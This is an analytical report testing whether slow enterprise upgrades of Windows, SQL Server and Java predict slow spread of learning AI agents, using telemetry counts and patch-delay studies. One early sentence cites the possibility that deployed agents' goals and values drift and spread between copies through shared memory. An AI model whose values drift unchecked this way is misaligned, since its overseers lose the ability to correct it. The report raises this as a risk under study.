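# Enterprise software upgrade lag as a precedent for the spread of AI capabilities

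## The argument from slow upgrades, and the terms it uses

In July 2026, nine months after Microsoft ended general support for Windows 10, about one in six business PCs still ran it. *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11* (Libeer, 2026) reports this figure for Windows machines at customers of Lansweeper, which makes software for tracking computer equipment. Businesses also run databases and language runtimes (the programs that execute code written in a language such as Java or Python) for years after newer versions appear. Upgrade lag is the delay between a new version's release and its everyday use in a firm. Some people treat it as a precedent for AI. They argue that if firms take years to accept a new version of Windows, they will presumably take years to accept AI agents that learn on the job.

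### The argument and the worry behind it

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the reasoning runs:

1. Businesses adopt new versions of software slowly, often years after release.
2. The causes are testing, compliance (showing auditors and regulators that a system meets the rules) and internal approval.
3. Those causes apply to AI agents too.
4. So a new AI capability, such as learning on the job, would spread through businesses over years and not all at once.

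A personal blog post, *Why enterprise AI is slow* (2026), gives an informal version of the argument. It describes an imagined corporate office where the company's own copy of GitLab, a platform on which programmers store and test code, is usually a few major versions behind. Staff there must choose their tools from a list of approved products that somebody probably wrote two years earlier. The commentary *Enterprises will be slow to adopt* predicts that large firms would hold back even from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, until others had contained, validated and regulated it. It also says that enterprises deploy software on timelines of 15 to 20 years. That figure does not prove a long upgrade lag, because a bank can keep one accounting product for twenty years and install a new version of it every spring.

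The causes in premise 2 are familiar to IT departments. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists reasons an organisation may be unable to patch or upgrade immediately, even when it knows its software has a security hole. It may have to wait for a scheduled outage, test the change, update programs that interact with the software, or train employees on new features.

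People make the argument from slow upgrades in reply to a worry that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel has put most clearly. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) complained that language models do not improve with practice as employees do, because they lose whatever they learn about a user's preferences by the end of a session. If developers fixed this, Patel wrote, copies of one model would work across the economy, each learning its own job. Unlike people, the copies could merge what they learned, so a single model would in effect learn every job at once. Patel thought such a system might become a superintelligence quite rapidly, even without better algorithms.

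The speed of that process depends on how many copies are at work and in how many kinds of job. Both depend on adoption, which slows when businesses delay upgrades. If businesses introduce learning agents one department at a time over a decade, shared experience accumulates slowly, and people have time to notice problems.

The worry also depends on pooling what a model learns from different users, and a model could learn from each user without this happening. Patel (2026), in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, distinguishes updating the weights that serve one user (weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine a model's responses) from combining many such updates in the main model. He acknowledges that pooling may be technically harder, but expects developers to manage it in time. Without pooling, an agent that learned one insurer's claims process would be useful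 to that insurer but would not improve anyone else's agent.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises the possibility that an agent's goals and values change after release, and that the changes spread from one running copy to another through shared memory banks. Slow adoption would also limit how many copies were exposed at any moment.

### Six terms

*Upgrade lag* is the time between the release of a new version and the start of its routine use in an organisation. If a supplier releases new payroll software in January 2024 and a firm first runs its ordinary monthly payroll on it in March 2026, the firm's upgrade lag is 26 months. A trial on two machines in the IT department does not count as routine use.

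A *version upgrade* is a move to a new major release, such as from Windows 10 to Windows 11, which may change how the software behaves or break other programs that rely on it. A *security patch* is a small fix to the version already in use, meant to leave its behaviour unchanged, such as a monthly Windows update that closes a security hole. Souppaya and Scarfone use "patching" more broadly, for any change to installed software that corrects a problem or adds a capability. The narrow sense is more useful for measuring lag, because a firm can install every security patch within days and still be running a version that is five years old.

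Some firms stay on an old version deliberately. A *long-term-support release* is a version whose supplier promises years of fixes without new features, so that customers can keep using it. Ticket machines typically use such releases because their operators don't want the software's appearance to change from year to year. Windows 10 has such editions, and Libeer notes that they have their own support dates, so some of the machines in the one-in-six figure are still maintained and protected.

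A *hosted model* is an AI model that runs on servers controlled by its supplier or a cloud provider and that customers reach over a network. Staff who open a chat assistant in a web browser are using one. When the supplier switches to a newer model, the customer's IT department doesn't install anything. Suppliers began hosting ordinary software earlier, and Souppaya and Scarfone describe renting software as a service as a way for an organisation to hand patching over to the vendor.

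A *learning-enabled agent* is an AI system that acts over many steps and keeps what it learns from its work, in stored notes or in changed model weights. For example, if a clerk corrects an invoice-processing agent once because bills from a certain builder need a project code, the agent applies the correction the next month without a reminder.

It matters in practice whether a system stores what it learns in notes or in its weights. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that save memories, revise their own instructions and test proposed changes while a person keeps the final approval, and calls these methods cheap, inspectable and reversible. Businesses can already buy something similar. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026), Microsoft's platform for building agents now has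 an optimizer that uses records of an agent's past work and experts' comments to propose and rank changes to the agent's instructions, skills and underlying model. The optimizer was still in preview in November 2026. Routinely changing the weights is harder, and Gradient Flow guesses that this will first take hold in high-volume, high-value work with clear feedback. On-the-job learning may therefore arrive gradually. Patel, too, expected in 2025 that a broken early version would come out well before a good one.

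### Release, availability and routine use

Much confusion about how fast AI spreads comes from treating three dates as one. The *release* is the day the supplier publishes a version. *Availability* to a customer is the day its staff can first use that version. *Routine use* begins when they do ordinary work with it.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, shows that the release of a hosted model, a customer's access to it and its actual use can happen at different times. On 1 September 2026 GitHub (2026) announced that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 was generally available in Copilot, but that the rollout would be gradual. On business plans the model stayed off until the customer's administrator enabled it. Enabling it meant acknowledging that Anthropic would retain prompts and outputs to run its safety checks, unless the firm had a special exemption. A programmer at a bank could therefore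 read about the model that day and wait months for a compliance officer to agree to the data terms. Or the administrator could enable the model that afternoon, and the programmer could keep using the old one out of habit.

That setting was an exception to a rule GitHub had just changed. Until the summer of 2026, an administrator had to turn on each new Copilot model by hand. GitHub's *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) announced in July that generally available models would be on by default, with one control for opting out. Models that require data retention and models with openly published weights stayed off by default. GitHub's *Global model policy generally available* (2026) describes enforcement reaching customers gradually between 26 August and 1 September. A business that does nothing now gets most new models, whereas with installed software it keeps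 the old version.

Even when a capability is available, most people may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. Use rose sharply when OpenAI made GPT-5 choose the kind of model automatically. Habit had kept people from switching, and OpenAI's change moved many of them without requiring them to decide.

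The nine months in the Windows example are counted from yet another date, the end of support for the old version. Windows 11 came out in October 2021, so a machine that still had not been upgraded in July 2026 was nearly five years behind the release.

### Where upgrades fall among the four stages

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who made the point about ChatGPT, distinguish four stages in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*. The stages are invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, and they argue that each has its own speed limits. These stages help to show where the upgrade record fits. A slide presentation by Narayanan with the same title adds examples and measures. It calls the last two stages early adoption and adaptation, and groups both under diffusion.

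| Stage | What happens | Example | Usual measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies build products on those methods | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps people at work | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
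| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society, and organisations change to suit it | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Once a supplier releases a new version of a database, invention and innovation are complete for that version. Upgrade lag measures adoption by individual firms. A figure such as the Windows share combines the adoption decisions of many firms, so it shows diffusion, but of a kind that requires little change, since an accountant who moves to a new version of Windows mostly keeps doing the same work. Diffusion in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense can require a firm to reorganize its work, and counts of operating systems contain almost no information about how long that takes.

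The scheme also bears on pooled learning. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much of an organisation's knowledge is tacit, and that firms may refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies. AI systems may therefore have to learn complex tasks separately in each organisation. If they are right, part of what slows Patel's scenario would remain even if every firm installed new software on the day of its release.

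### A first agent is a new purchase

An upgrade replaces a product that a firm already has. The firm knows what the product is for, who uses it and which budget covers it, and if it postpones the upgrade, the old version keeps working. A firm's first AI agent is a new purchase that doesn't replace an earlier version. This could make agents spread faster than upgrades, because the gain may be much larger than the gain from a new database release. It could also slow their spread, because the buyer has to settle questions that an upgrade seldom raises, such as which work to hand over, what data the agent may read and who answers for its mistakes.

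Turning on learning in an agent that a firm already uses is a separate kind of event, and the one that matters most for the worry about pooled experience. It resembles an upgrade because the product is already in place. But if the agent runs on a hosted model, the supplier may be able to make the change, and the customer might only have to leave a setting unchanged.

Each premise of the analogy therefore needs testing. One premise is that testing, compliance and approval cause the delay. Patel's 2025 essay argues instead that the largest US companies had not transformed their work with language models because the models lacked abilities the work required, above all learning on the job, and not because management was stodgy. If that is the main cause, a model that could learn on the job would remove the obstacle that slowed earlier adoption, and the upgrade record would be a poor guide to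 what happened next.

The claim that the same causes apply to AI agents has better support, at least for model weights. Gradient Flow expects teams to want strong answers on privacy, regression testing (checking that a change has not broken what worked before), audit and rollback before they let a deployed model routinely alter itself. A database administrator would list similar concerns. GitHub's new default is evidence against the claim, because it lets a model into a business without anyone there approving that specific model.

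Whether the premise of slow adoption holds also depends on which firms it describes. The one PC in six still on Windows 10 represents the slowest part of the market, and by the same count nearly four in five Windows machines had already moved to Windows 11. How soon shared learning could begin to matter depends much more on the firms that move first.

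## How long businesses take to change operating systems, databases and runtimes

No public register records which software versions businesses run. The best figures come from companies whose products, such as inventory tools and performance monitors, automatically report back from customers' machines. These reports, called telemetry, are more reliable than asking managers, but they cover only firms that bought the product, and even a sample of millions of machines doesn't correct for that.

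### Windows on business PCs

*Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2025) reported that Windows 11 ran on 60.1% of the more than 8 million Windows devices in Lansweeper's data by mid-September 2025, nearly four years after its release. Its share had risen by 26.3 percentage points since the start of that year and by 9.5 points since July, so it was about 34% in January and 51% in July. (Dochy writes both increases as percentages, but percentage points fit Lansweeper's other figures better.) Windows 11 therefore took about three years and nine months to reach half the machines in the sample.

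Libeer tracks the share of Windows machines in Lansweeper's data that still run Windows 10. The share was roughly half in mid-2025 and in the low to mid 40s on 14 October 2025, when Microsoft ended general support. It fell to about 18.6% by June 2026 and 16.9% in July.

Dochy's and Libeer's figures are slightly inconsistent. In Dochy's September 2025 snapshot, everything other than Windows 11 accounted for 39.9%, yet Libeer puts Windows 10 alone above 40% a month later. Businesses seldom move machines back to an older Windows, so the two counts probably cover different groups of customers, and differences of a few points between them mean little.

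Lansweeper's sample is probably biased in both directions. Firms that pay for a tool to track their equipment may also be more careful than average about upgrading it. But the tool finds machines that an IT manager would forget to mention. Dochy notes that many organisations have abandoned computers that are idle but still connected to the network, and these count the same as computers in use. Lansweeper also markets its inventory tool as an aid to migration, so it has a commercial reason to stress how much upgrading remains.

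Large firms were ahead of small ones in moving off Windows 10. In July 2026 it ran on 16.6% of machines at enterprises and 21.4% at small and medium-sized businesses. This counts against blaming slow upgrades on layers of corporate approval, because small firms have fewer layers. Libeer's explanation is that cost holds small firms back, while large ones treat an unsupported operating system as an unacceptable security risk. The overall figure was 16.9%. If those two groups make up the whole sample, enterprises own about 94% of the machines in it, so the overall figure mainly describes large firms.

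Libeer also cites the research firm Omdia, which found that roughly two-thirds of enterprises had completed their move by the deadline. This is hard to reconcile with Lansweeper's own count, because the remaining third would have to own nearly all of the 40-odd per cent of machines still on Windows 10. Some firms probably call a migration complete when they still have exceptions, or machines they don't know about.

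The share of machines on Windows 10 varied more by industry than by size of firm. It was 23.0% in healthcare and pharmaceuticals, 22.7% in consumer and retail businesses, 18.0% in manufacturing, and 11% to 12% in technology, telecom and logistics.

Old hardware explains little of this. Windows 11 has stricter hardware requirements than Windows 10, but only 2.8% of the remaining Windows 10 machines fail to meet them, or about 0.5% of all Windows machines in the sample. In healthcare, the figure is 1.1% of the remaining machines. Nearly all hospital PCs still on Windows 10 could run Windows 11, so something else is delaying the upgrade, such as the certification of medical equipment.

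Few firms chose Windows 10 for its long-term-support editions. According to Dochy, these have historically made up less than 4% of Windows 10 machines. When Windows 10 ran on half of all machines, these editions ran on at most 2%. Even if all of those machines still ran Windows 10 in July 2026, they would make up only about an eighth of the Windows 10 machines left.

A small share of machines can stay on old versions of Windows for years after support ends. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP in April 2014 and for Windows 7 in January 2020. In Lansweeper's July 2026 figures, between 2% and 4% of machines ran something other than Windows 10 or Windows 11, a group that includes XP, Windows 7 and Windows 8.1.

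### Has the move off Windows 10 slowed down?

Libeer writes that migration "has slowed to a crawl" and that the machines that were easy to migrate have already been moved. Windows 10's share does look to be falling more slowly, by 1.7 percentage points between June and July 2026, compared with about three points a month between October 2025 and June 2026.

But there were also far fewer machines left to move. A better measure is the *exit rate*, the share of machines still on the old version that leave it in a given month. If a version's share falls from S to S′ over n months, and the total number of machines stays about the same, then

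exit rate = 1 − (S′ / S)^(1/n)

If the October share was 43%, the fall to 18.6% over the eight months after the deadline means that an average of about 10% of the remaining machines left each month (the eighth root of 18.6/43 is 0.90).

| Period | Windows 10 share | Points lost per month | Exit rate per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 to October 2025 (about 3.5 months) | 50% to 43% | 2.0 | 4% |
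| October 2025 to June 2026 (8 months) | 43% to 18.6% | 3.1 | 10% |
| June to July 2026 (about 1 month) | 18.6% to 16.9% | 1.7 | 9% |

At a steady decline of 10% a month, the share would have fallen from 18.6% in June to 16.7% in July, close to the 16.9% that Lansweeper counted. The slowdown Libeer describes is therefore almost entirely the result of a constant exit rate applied to fewer remaining machines. However, one month is a short interval, and if the two counts were really six weeks apart, the monthly rate was closer to 6%.

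The jump from 4% to 10% is less certain, because it depends on the October figure that doesn't fit Dochy's. With Dochy's snapshot instead, the share of machines not yet on Windows 11 fell by about 5% a month from January to July 2025, by 10% a month from July to September, and by about 6% a month from then until July 2026. On this reading, businesses moved fastest just before the deadline and slowed down afterwards. It is unclear from the sources which version is right, but in both, businesses sped up around the deadline and kept leaving Windows 10 afterwards.

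A constant exit rate also produces a long tail, even if nobody becomes more reluctant to upgrade. If 10% of the remaining machines continue to leave Windows 10 each month, its share will take about another year from July 2026 to fall below 5%, and more than two years to reach 1%. If some machines can't move, the exit rate will start to fall. One sign that such machines exist is that 3.8% of the remaining Windows 10 machines at large enterprises can't run Windows 11, compared with an average of 2.8%. Libeer suggests this is because these companies moved the easy ones first.

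### SQL Server

Businesses upgrade databases more slowly than desktops. SQL Server is Microsoft's database, which firms use to store records such as orders and payroll. Brent Ozar's consulting firm ran SQL ConstantCare, a monitoring service that collected data from customers' SQL Servers once a day. Every quarter the firm published a count of the versions those servers were running.

In spring 2026, SQL Server 2019 was the most common version, running on 42% of servers, according to Brent Ozar Unlimited's *SQL ConstantCare® Population Report* (2026). SQL Server 2022 ran on 31%, and SQL Server 2025, which had been on sale since November 2025, ran on 1%. Another 2% of databases ran on Microsoft's cloud service, which Microsoft upgrades, and that share had not changed for several quarters.

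One per cent after five months is normal for SQL Server. According to the same report, SQL Server 2019 took a year to pass a tenth of servers, and SQL Server 2022 took a year and a half. The firm's figure for the 2022 version may be too short. In its summer 2024 count, Brent Ozar Unlimited announced that the version was "finally" running on one server in ten, two years after release. But that version came out in November 2022, so the true interval was probably between 18 and 21 months.

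Once a version catches on, it can remain the most common for years. In summer 2022, the six-year-old SQL Server 2016 was still the most common version among 3,151 servers, according to Curated SQL's *The SQL ConstantCare Population Report*. SQL Server 2019 later overtook it and had a 48% share by spring 2024, which Curated SQL reported was the highest for any version in three years of counts.

SQL Server 2017 never had such a period. In the winter 2026 report, Brent Ozar Unlimited recalled that the 2017 version's share peaked at 24% in 2020, about three years after release. The firm said this version had come out too soon after the 2016 one, and that customers setting up new servers had gone straight to 2019. It found nothing wrong with the product itself.

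The people who pay for a monitoring service are not typical SQL Server users. SQLServerCentral's *The Choice of SQL Server Version* calls them a self-selecting group and says the service suits companies without skilled database administrators. Curated SQL adds that customers must know of Ozar's work and have the money for his help.

A much larger count suggests that Brent Ozar Unlimited's sample overrepresents newer versions of SQL Server. In 2024, Lansweeper scanned more than a million SQL Server installations, according to TechRadar's *A shockingly high number of active SQL servers are no longer supported*. Microsoft had already stopped supporting 19.8% of them, and another 12% ran SQL Server 2014, which was about to lose support. Nearly a third therefore ran the 2014 version or older, compared with 6% in Brent Ozar Unlimited's count a year later, in summer 2025. Some of the difference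 may come from forgotten test installations, which Lansweeper's scan would find but nobody would pay to have monitored.

Ozar (2026), in *We're Discontinuing SQL ConstantCare and the Consultant Toolkit. Here's Why*, announced in June 2026 that SQL ConstantCare was closing, so there will be no more quarterly data. He was closing it partly because attacks discovered with AI had made it frightening to store customers' data. He also acknowledged that his 2018 forecast, that new databases would go onto a cloud platform by default within about ten years, had not come true.

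The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft dates the end of support for SQL Server 2016 to July 2026. The counts stopped a month earlier, so they don't show what customers did after the deadline. In the year before the deadline, the version's share fell from 15% to 9%, an exit rate of about 4% a month. That is close to Libeer's figure for Windows 10 in the months before its own deadline.

### How old is the average database?

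The *mean age* of the version in use reduces a list of version shares to one number, which is easier to compare with other figures. It is the average number of years since each version's release, weighted by the version's share. The table uses the spring 2026 shares, measures ages to April 2026, and leaves out the 2% in Microsoft's cloud.

| Version | Released | Share of servers | Age in years | Years since a newer version came out |
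|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Server 2025 | November 2025 | 1% | 0.4 | 0 |
| SQL Server 2022 | November 2022 | 31% | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| SQL Server 2019 | November 2019 | 42% | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| SQL Server 2017 | October 2017 | 9% | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| SQL Server 2016 | June 2016 | 9% | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| SQL Server 2014 and older | April 2014 | 6% | 12.0 | 9.8 |

The ages multiplied by the shares add up to 611, and dividing by 98 gives 6.2 years. This is slightly too low, because it treats every older server as if it ran the 2014 version.

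The 6.2-year figure is the age of a typical database, not the time these firms take to upgrade. A company that installed SQL Server 2019 in early 2020 upgraded within months of its release, but if it has kept that version, its database is now more than six years old. For three of those years, no newer version was available. The last column of the table counts only the time since a newer version came out, which averages about 3.6 years.

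The same calculation for summer 2025 gives a mean age of about 6.0 years, so the mean rose by roughly a quarter of a year over the following nine months. It would have risen by three quarters of a year if nobody had upgraded. Customers were replacing old databases fast enough to offset most of this ageing.

### Java

A new version of Java, a language common in business software, comes out every six months. Every two or three years, one of these versions is a long-term-support release, and businesses almost always use those releases. ITPro's *Why Java 17 growth is ‘exploding’* reported in 2024 that fewer than 2% of the applications monitored by New Relic, which sells software for tracking the performance of programs, used a version without long-term support.

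Many applications stayed on Java 8 for years after its replacement was available. Java 8 came out in 2014, and Java 11, the next long-term support version, came out in 2018. New Relic's *2022 State of the Java Ecosystem* (2022) reports that 84% of applications were still on Java 8 in 2020 and 11% were on Java 11. By 2022, the shares were 46% and 48%. New Relic's *2023 State of the Java Ecosystem* (2023) put Java 8 at nearly 33%, and a year later it was at 28.8%.

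The slowdown in moving away from Java 8 is real, unlike the apparent one for Windows 10. Java 8 lost about a quarter of its remaining applications each year from 2020 to 2022, more than a quarter from 2022 to 2023, and about an eighth from 2023 to 2024.

Newer versions seem to be catching on sooner. New Relic's *2024 State of the Java Ecosystem* (2024) found Java 21 on 1.4% of applications six months after its release, compared with 0.37% for Java 17 at the same age. Java 17 rose from 9% to 35% between 2023 and 2024. Datadog's *State of Java* (2026), published on 2 December, is the most recent count and draws on hundreds of thousands of services in live use. Both companies sell monitoring tools. Java 21 now leads with 40%, followed by Java 17 with 31%. Java 25, released in September 2025, has 9%, and Java 8 and Java 11 together have 16%.

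New Relic's and Datadog's figures shouldn't be combined into one trend line, because the companies have different customers and Datadog's data came from a profiler, a tool that measures where a running program spends its time. Teams that install a profiler probably maintain their software better than most. Neither count is likely to include an old Java program that calculates pensions on a server untouched since 2015.

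Surveys make adoption look even faster. The Eclipse Foundation (2025), which oversees standards for business Java, found that 43% of developers in its survey used Java 21, up from 30% in 2024. In spring 2024, 1.4% of the applications in New Relic's telemetry ran Java 21. The two figures measure different things. A developer with one program on Java 21 and nine on older versions can truthfully report using Java 21, but telemetry counts all ten programs. Much of what people read about the adoption of new technology, including AI, comes from surveys like this.

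### How overlapping support lets firms skip releases

Suppliers usually support several versions at once. Microsoft supports each version of SQL Server for about ten years and releases a new one about every three. A firm that installed SQL Server 2016 when it came out could keep it until July 2026 and then move directly to the 2022 or 2025 version. It would upgrade once in a decade and skip the 2017 and 2019 versions. *SQL Server 2016 end of support* (Low, 2026) compares these two upgrades for owners of the 2016 version.

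A firm that waits until support runs out generally upgrades once per support period, however many versions the supplier publishes in the meantime. If the supplier releases versions more often, the firm skips more of them. A firm going from Java 17 to Java 21, for example, skips Java 18, 19 and 20.

Support periods also distort the most popular measure of neglect, the share of systems running a version that the supplier no longer supports. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026) found that 23% of services written in Go used an unsupported version, compared with 13% for PHP and 10% for Java. Go's developers support each version for one year, while PHP's developers support each for four. Datadog suspects that this difference explains much of Go's higher share. A Go service can count as neglected 13 months after its version of Go came out, while a nine-year-old version of SQL Server was still supported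 in spring 2026.

### Technical lag

Researchers who study software have a measure that doesn't depend on support dates. They call it *technical lag*, and the usual version of it is the time since the first newer release that a system has missed. Decan, Mens and Constantinou (2018), in *On the evolution of technical lag in the npm package dependency network*, define it for dependencies, the ready-made components that a program relies on:

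lag of dependency d at time t = t − (release date of the earliest newer version that d rules out)

If d excludes no newer version, the lag is zero. Suppose a billing program accepts small fixes to version 1 of a calendar component, but not version 2, which comes out on 1 March. On 1 September the lag is six months, even if version 3 came out in June. A program with many components has the longest lag of any of them. The 3.6 years calculated for SQL Server is the same kind of average, but for whole databases instead of components.

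Decan and colleagues applied this to npm, the main public library of components for JavaScript. They analysed 1.4 million releases of 120,000 packages, using data up to November 2017. About one dependency in four and two releases in five were behind. From 2015 onwards, the average lag was 7 to 9 months.

That average includes only the releases that lagged at all. *Technical Lag as Latent Technical Debt* (Panter and Eisty, 2026), a review of 18 studies, repeats it as the typical lag without mentioning this restriction. If three releases in five have no lag, the average over all releases is only about three months. The lag also varies widely. A quarter of the lagging releases were less than 52 days behind, and another quarter were more than 284 days behind.

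The npm figures may understate how long businesses take to update. Decan and colleagues left out packages that had not changed since January 2017, which removed most of the abandoned ones. They also studied the people who write and publish components, many of whom update for pleasure or reputation, while a business running those components has other work to do.

Datadog's DevSecOps study comes closer to business use, because it covers tens of thousands of applications belonging to Datadog's customers. The median dependency was 278 days behind its latest major version in January 2026, up from 215 days a year earlier. For Java the median was 492 days, so customers were running fairly recent versions of Java with dependencies well over a year behind. Constant practice at changing software shortens the lag, but teams that released new versions of their own programs daily still had a median lag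 of 172 days, against 295 days for teams that released less than once a month.

Some of the lag comes from the suppliers of the software a business uses. Panter and Eisty describe research on Docker images, which bundle a program with the parts of the operating system it needs. People usually build them on top of somebody else's image. Nearly 70% of popular images built this way contained an outdated base, and the median delay was 5.6 months. Linux distributions (ready-to-install versions of the Linux operating system) also differ in how quickly they adopt new software. Arch Linux aims for the newest version of everything, while CentOS deliberately holds back for the sake of stability, so a firm that installs every CentOS update on the day it comes out will still run old software.

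### A slow start, a rush and a long tail

Early adoption is similar across operating systems, databases and runtimes. Very few businesses switch in the first six months, and it takes one to two years for a tenth of the sample to switch.

| Version | Early share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | 34% after 3¼ years | 79% after 4¾ years |
| SQL Server 2019 | 10% after about a year | 48% after about 4½ years |
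| SQL Server 2022 | 10% after 18 to 21 months | 31% after about 3½ years |
| Java 17 | 0.4% after six months | 35% after about 2½ years |
| Java 21 | 1.4% after six months | 40% after about 3¼ years |
| Java 25 | 9% after 14 months | |

The rush to upgrade around the end of support is clearest for Windows. Windows 11 took 39 months to reach a third of machines, then gained another 45 percentage points in the 18 months around the Windows 10 deadline. Database upgrades picked up earlier. In its autumn 2025 count, Brent Ozar Unlimited reported a jump in the first quarter of that year, when customers replaced many SQL Server 2016 machines with the 2022 version, more than a year before support for the 2016 version ended. These figures show no comparable rush for Java, which has no single deadline because several companies issue their own builds and set their own dates.

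Some old versions lose their remaining users much faster than others. In the summer of 2026, Windows 10 was still losing about a tenth of its remaining machines each month. Servers on SQL Server 2014 or older made up 6% of Ozar's sample in every quarter from summer 2025 to spring 2026, although Microsoft had ended normal support for the 2014 version in July 2024. Even allowing for rounding, fewer than 2% of them can have left each month. A single quarter's share would not have shown this difference, and a forecast that assumed the same rate of decline for both would be badly wrong.

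These figures all describe systems, and one firm can own both up-to-date and outdated systems. Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied were using some third-party component within a day of its release, often because a tool fetched the newest version automatically. Many of those organisations must also own components more than a year out of date. A firm with ten-year-old databases could therefore be among the first to use AI agents.

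## What happens inside a firm between a release and its use

In June 2018, some servers at an Australian state health agency still ran versions 7 and 8 of Internet Explorer, and the agency needed them on version 11. The task was planned to take one week. In early September, a price quote was waiting for the agency's approval. In mid-October, somebody still had to confirm that approval, and the contractor who maintained the servers still had to list which ones needed the upgrade. The task closed on 23 May 2019, eleven months after it began.

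In *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management*, Dissanayake, Zahedi and colleagues (2022) reproduce entries from a log of patching work that an agency and its contractor kept. Most of the log is about security patches, but these entries are about a browser version upgrade. They concern a quote, an approval and a list, and none records a fault in the new browser. Counts of the versions in use can't show what happens during the months that such an upgrade takes.

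### From inventory to exceptions

Suppose a hospital wants to move 2,000 PCs from Windows 10 to Windows 11. *Change control* is a firm's procedure for proposing, testing, approving, scheduling and reversing changes to its systems. A careful hospital might take the upgrade through eight steps, though many firms skip some of them or change the order.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What usually stalls it | Who can stop it |
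|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Network scans, purchase records | A list of affected machines and programs | Machines that nobody recorded | Teams that don't supply their details |
| Compatibility tests | The new version, test machines | A list of what works and what breaks | Old programs, poor test facilities | IT staff, the owner of a program that fails |
| Supplier certification | The new version, the supplier's product | A promise to support the two together | The supplier's own timetable | The supplier |
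| Validation | Written requirements, a test plan | Signed evidence that the system does its job | Paperwork, repeated tests | The quality department |
| Approval | Test results, a schedule, a plan for reversal | Permission and a date | Missing information, periods when changes are banned | A change board, a manager, a department that would lose service |
| Pilot | The approved version, a few users | Reports of faults | Faults that appear only in rare tasks | IT staff, pilot users |
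| Staged rollout | Batches of machines | Upgraded machines | Outages, failed installations | Department heads, IT staff |
| Exceptions | Machines that can't move | A record of each one and the reason | No date for ending the exception | The security team |

Taking inventory can also cause delays. Dissanayake and colleagues found that the agency and its contractor had no shared online record of their servers, so staff had to wait for one another to send current details.

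Firms vary a lot in how they test updates. *Not as easy as just update* (2024) reports a 2021 survey of 220 system administrators. Only 36% used a dedicated test environment, meaning a set of machines that imitates the ones in daily use. About half tested by updating some machines before the rest, and 12% did no testing. Test environments also miss problems. If every test PC has one monitor, testing won't reveal that an update disables a radiologist's second monitor.

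A firm can also wait for others to find the faults in a patch. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) describes administrators who install a patch early and post the results on a forum, with details of their system. *Not as easy as just update* cites a 2002 model by Beattie and colleagues, in which the best times to install a patch were 10 and 30 days after its release. By then early users had found errors and the supplier had corrected them. Part of the delay is therefore useful because the firm learns whether the patch has faults, but only if others install it first.

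For some work, rules require *validation*, which is documented proof that a particular version of a system does what it should. Lansweeper's Esben Dochy said in Computer Weekly's *A fifth of PC devices still on Windows 10* that any change of operating system on certified medical equipment can trigger recertification. The hospital doesn't control that process, because the supplier does the work. In retail, Dochy said, compliance or warranty terms tie many devices to one version of the operating system.

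Patches seem to need less approval from management than the argument from slow upgrades suggests. In the survey of 220 administrators, 81% said they or their team made the final decision about installing a patch. Only 18% mentioned a manager or other executive, although respondents could choose several answers. Version upgrades probably need management approval more often, because they cost more and change how people work. The browser upgrade in Australia, for example, needed somebody to approve a quote.

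Next, the hospital installs Windows 11 for a pilot group, perhaps its IT staff and some volunteers, and then for everyone else in batches. Batches take longer than a single rollout, but a fault reaches fewer machines before somebody notices. CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024 lacked this safeguard. Each batch also needs a time when the machines can be off. The Australian agency usually allowed four hours for a round of patching. On one day in May 2017, staff had finished only 73% of the planned installations by late morning and had to arrange two more sessions. One participant in the study said they always phoned the ambulance service before patching its systems, even when they already had approval.

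Better technology can remove much of this delay. In *Security, Availability, and Multiple Information Sources* (2020), an administrator describes updating three times a year under Solaris 10, an operating system whose updates required long outages. Solaris 11 updates need almost no downtime and are easy to reverse, and after moving to it, the administrator updated once a week.

Some machines will fail the tests or depend on a supplier who hasn't certified Windows 11. The hospital records these as exceptions, which can last for years. *Mind Your Own Business* (Kotzias, Bilge and colleagues, 2019) studied 28,000 enterprises and found that 43% still had at least one machine on Windows XP in 2017, three years after its support ended. These machines made up less than 1% of the total.

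### Hologic's monthly patch lists

Hologic makes medical equipment, including an imaging workstation called InSight that runs the 2016 long-term-support edition of Windows 10. Every month the company publishes a list of the Microsoft patches it has validated for the workstation.

Microsoft releases its regular patches on the second Tuesday of the month, which in July 2026 was the 14th. Hologic's *Microsoft Windows 10 Enterprise 2016 LTSB Patch release July 2026* (2026) lists two patches and is dated 7 August, 24 days later. Its *Microsoft Windows 10 Enterprise 2016 LTSB Patch release June 2026* (2026) lists three and is dated 6 July, 27 days after Microsoft's June release.

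By the time Hologic publishes a list, the next patches are almost due. The June list came out eight days before Microsoft's July release, and the July list four days before the August one. A hospital that installed every patch on the day Hologic listed it would have been fully up to date for 12 of the 63 days between 9 June and 11 August. Most hospitals would be up to date for fewer days, because they have to find a time to restart the workstation. The Australian agency allowed four weeks from a patch's release to the end of installation. On that timetable, a hospital waiting for Hologic's lists would have had between one and four days to install the patches.

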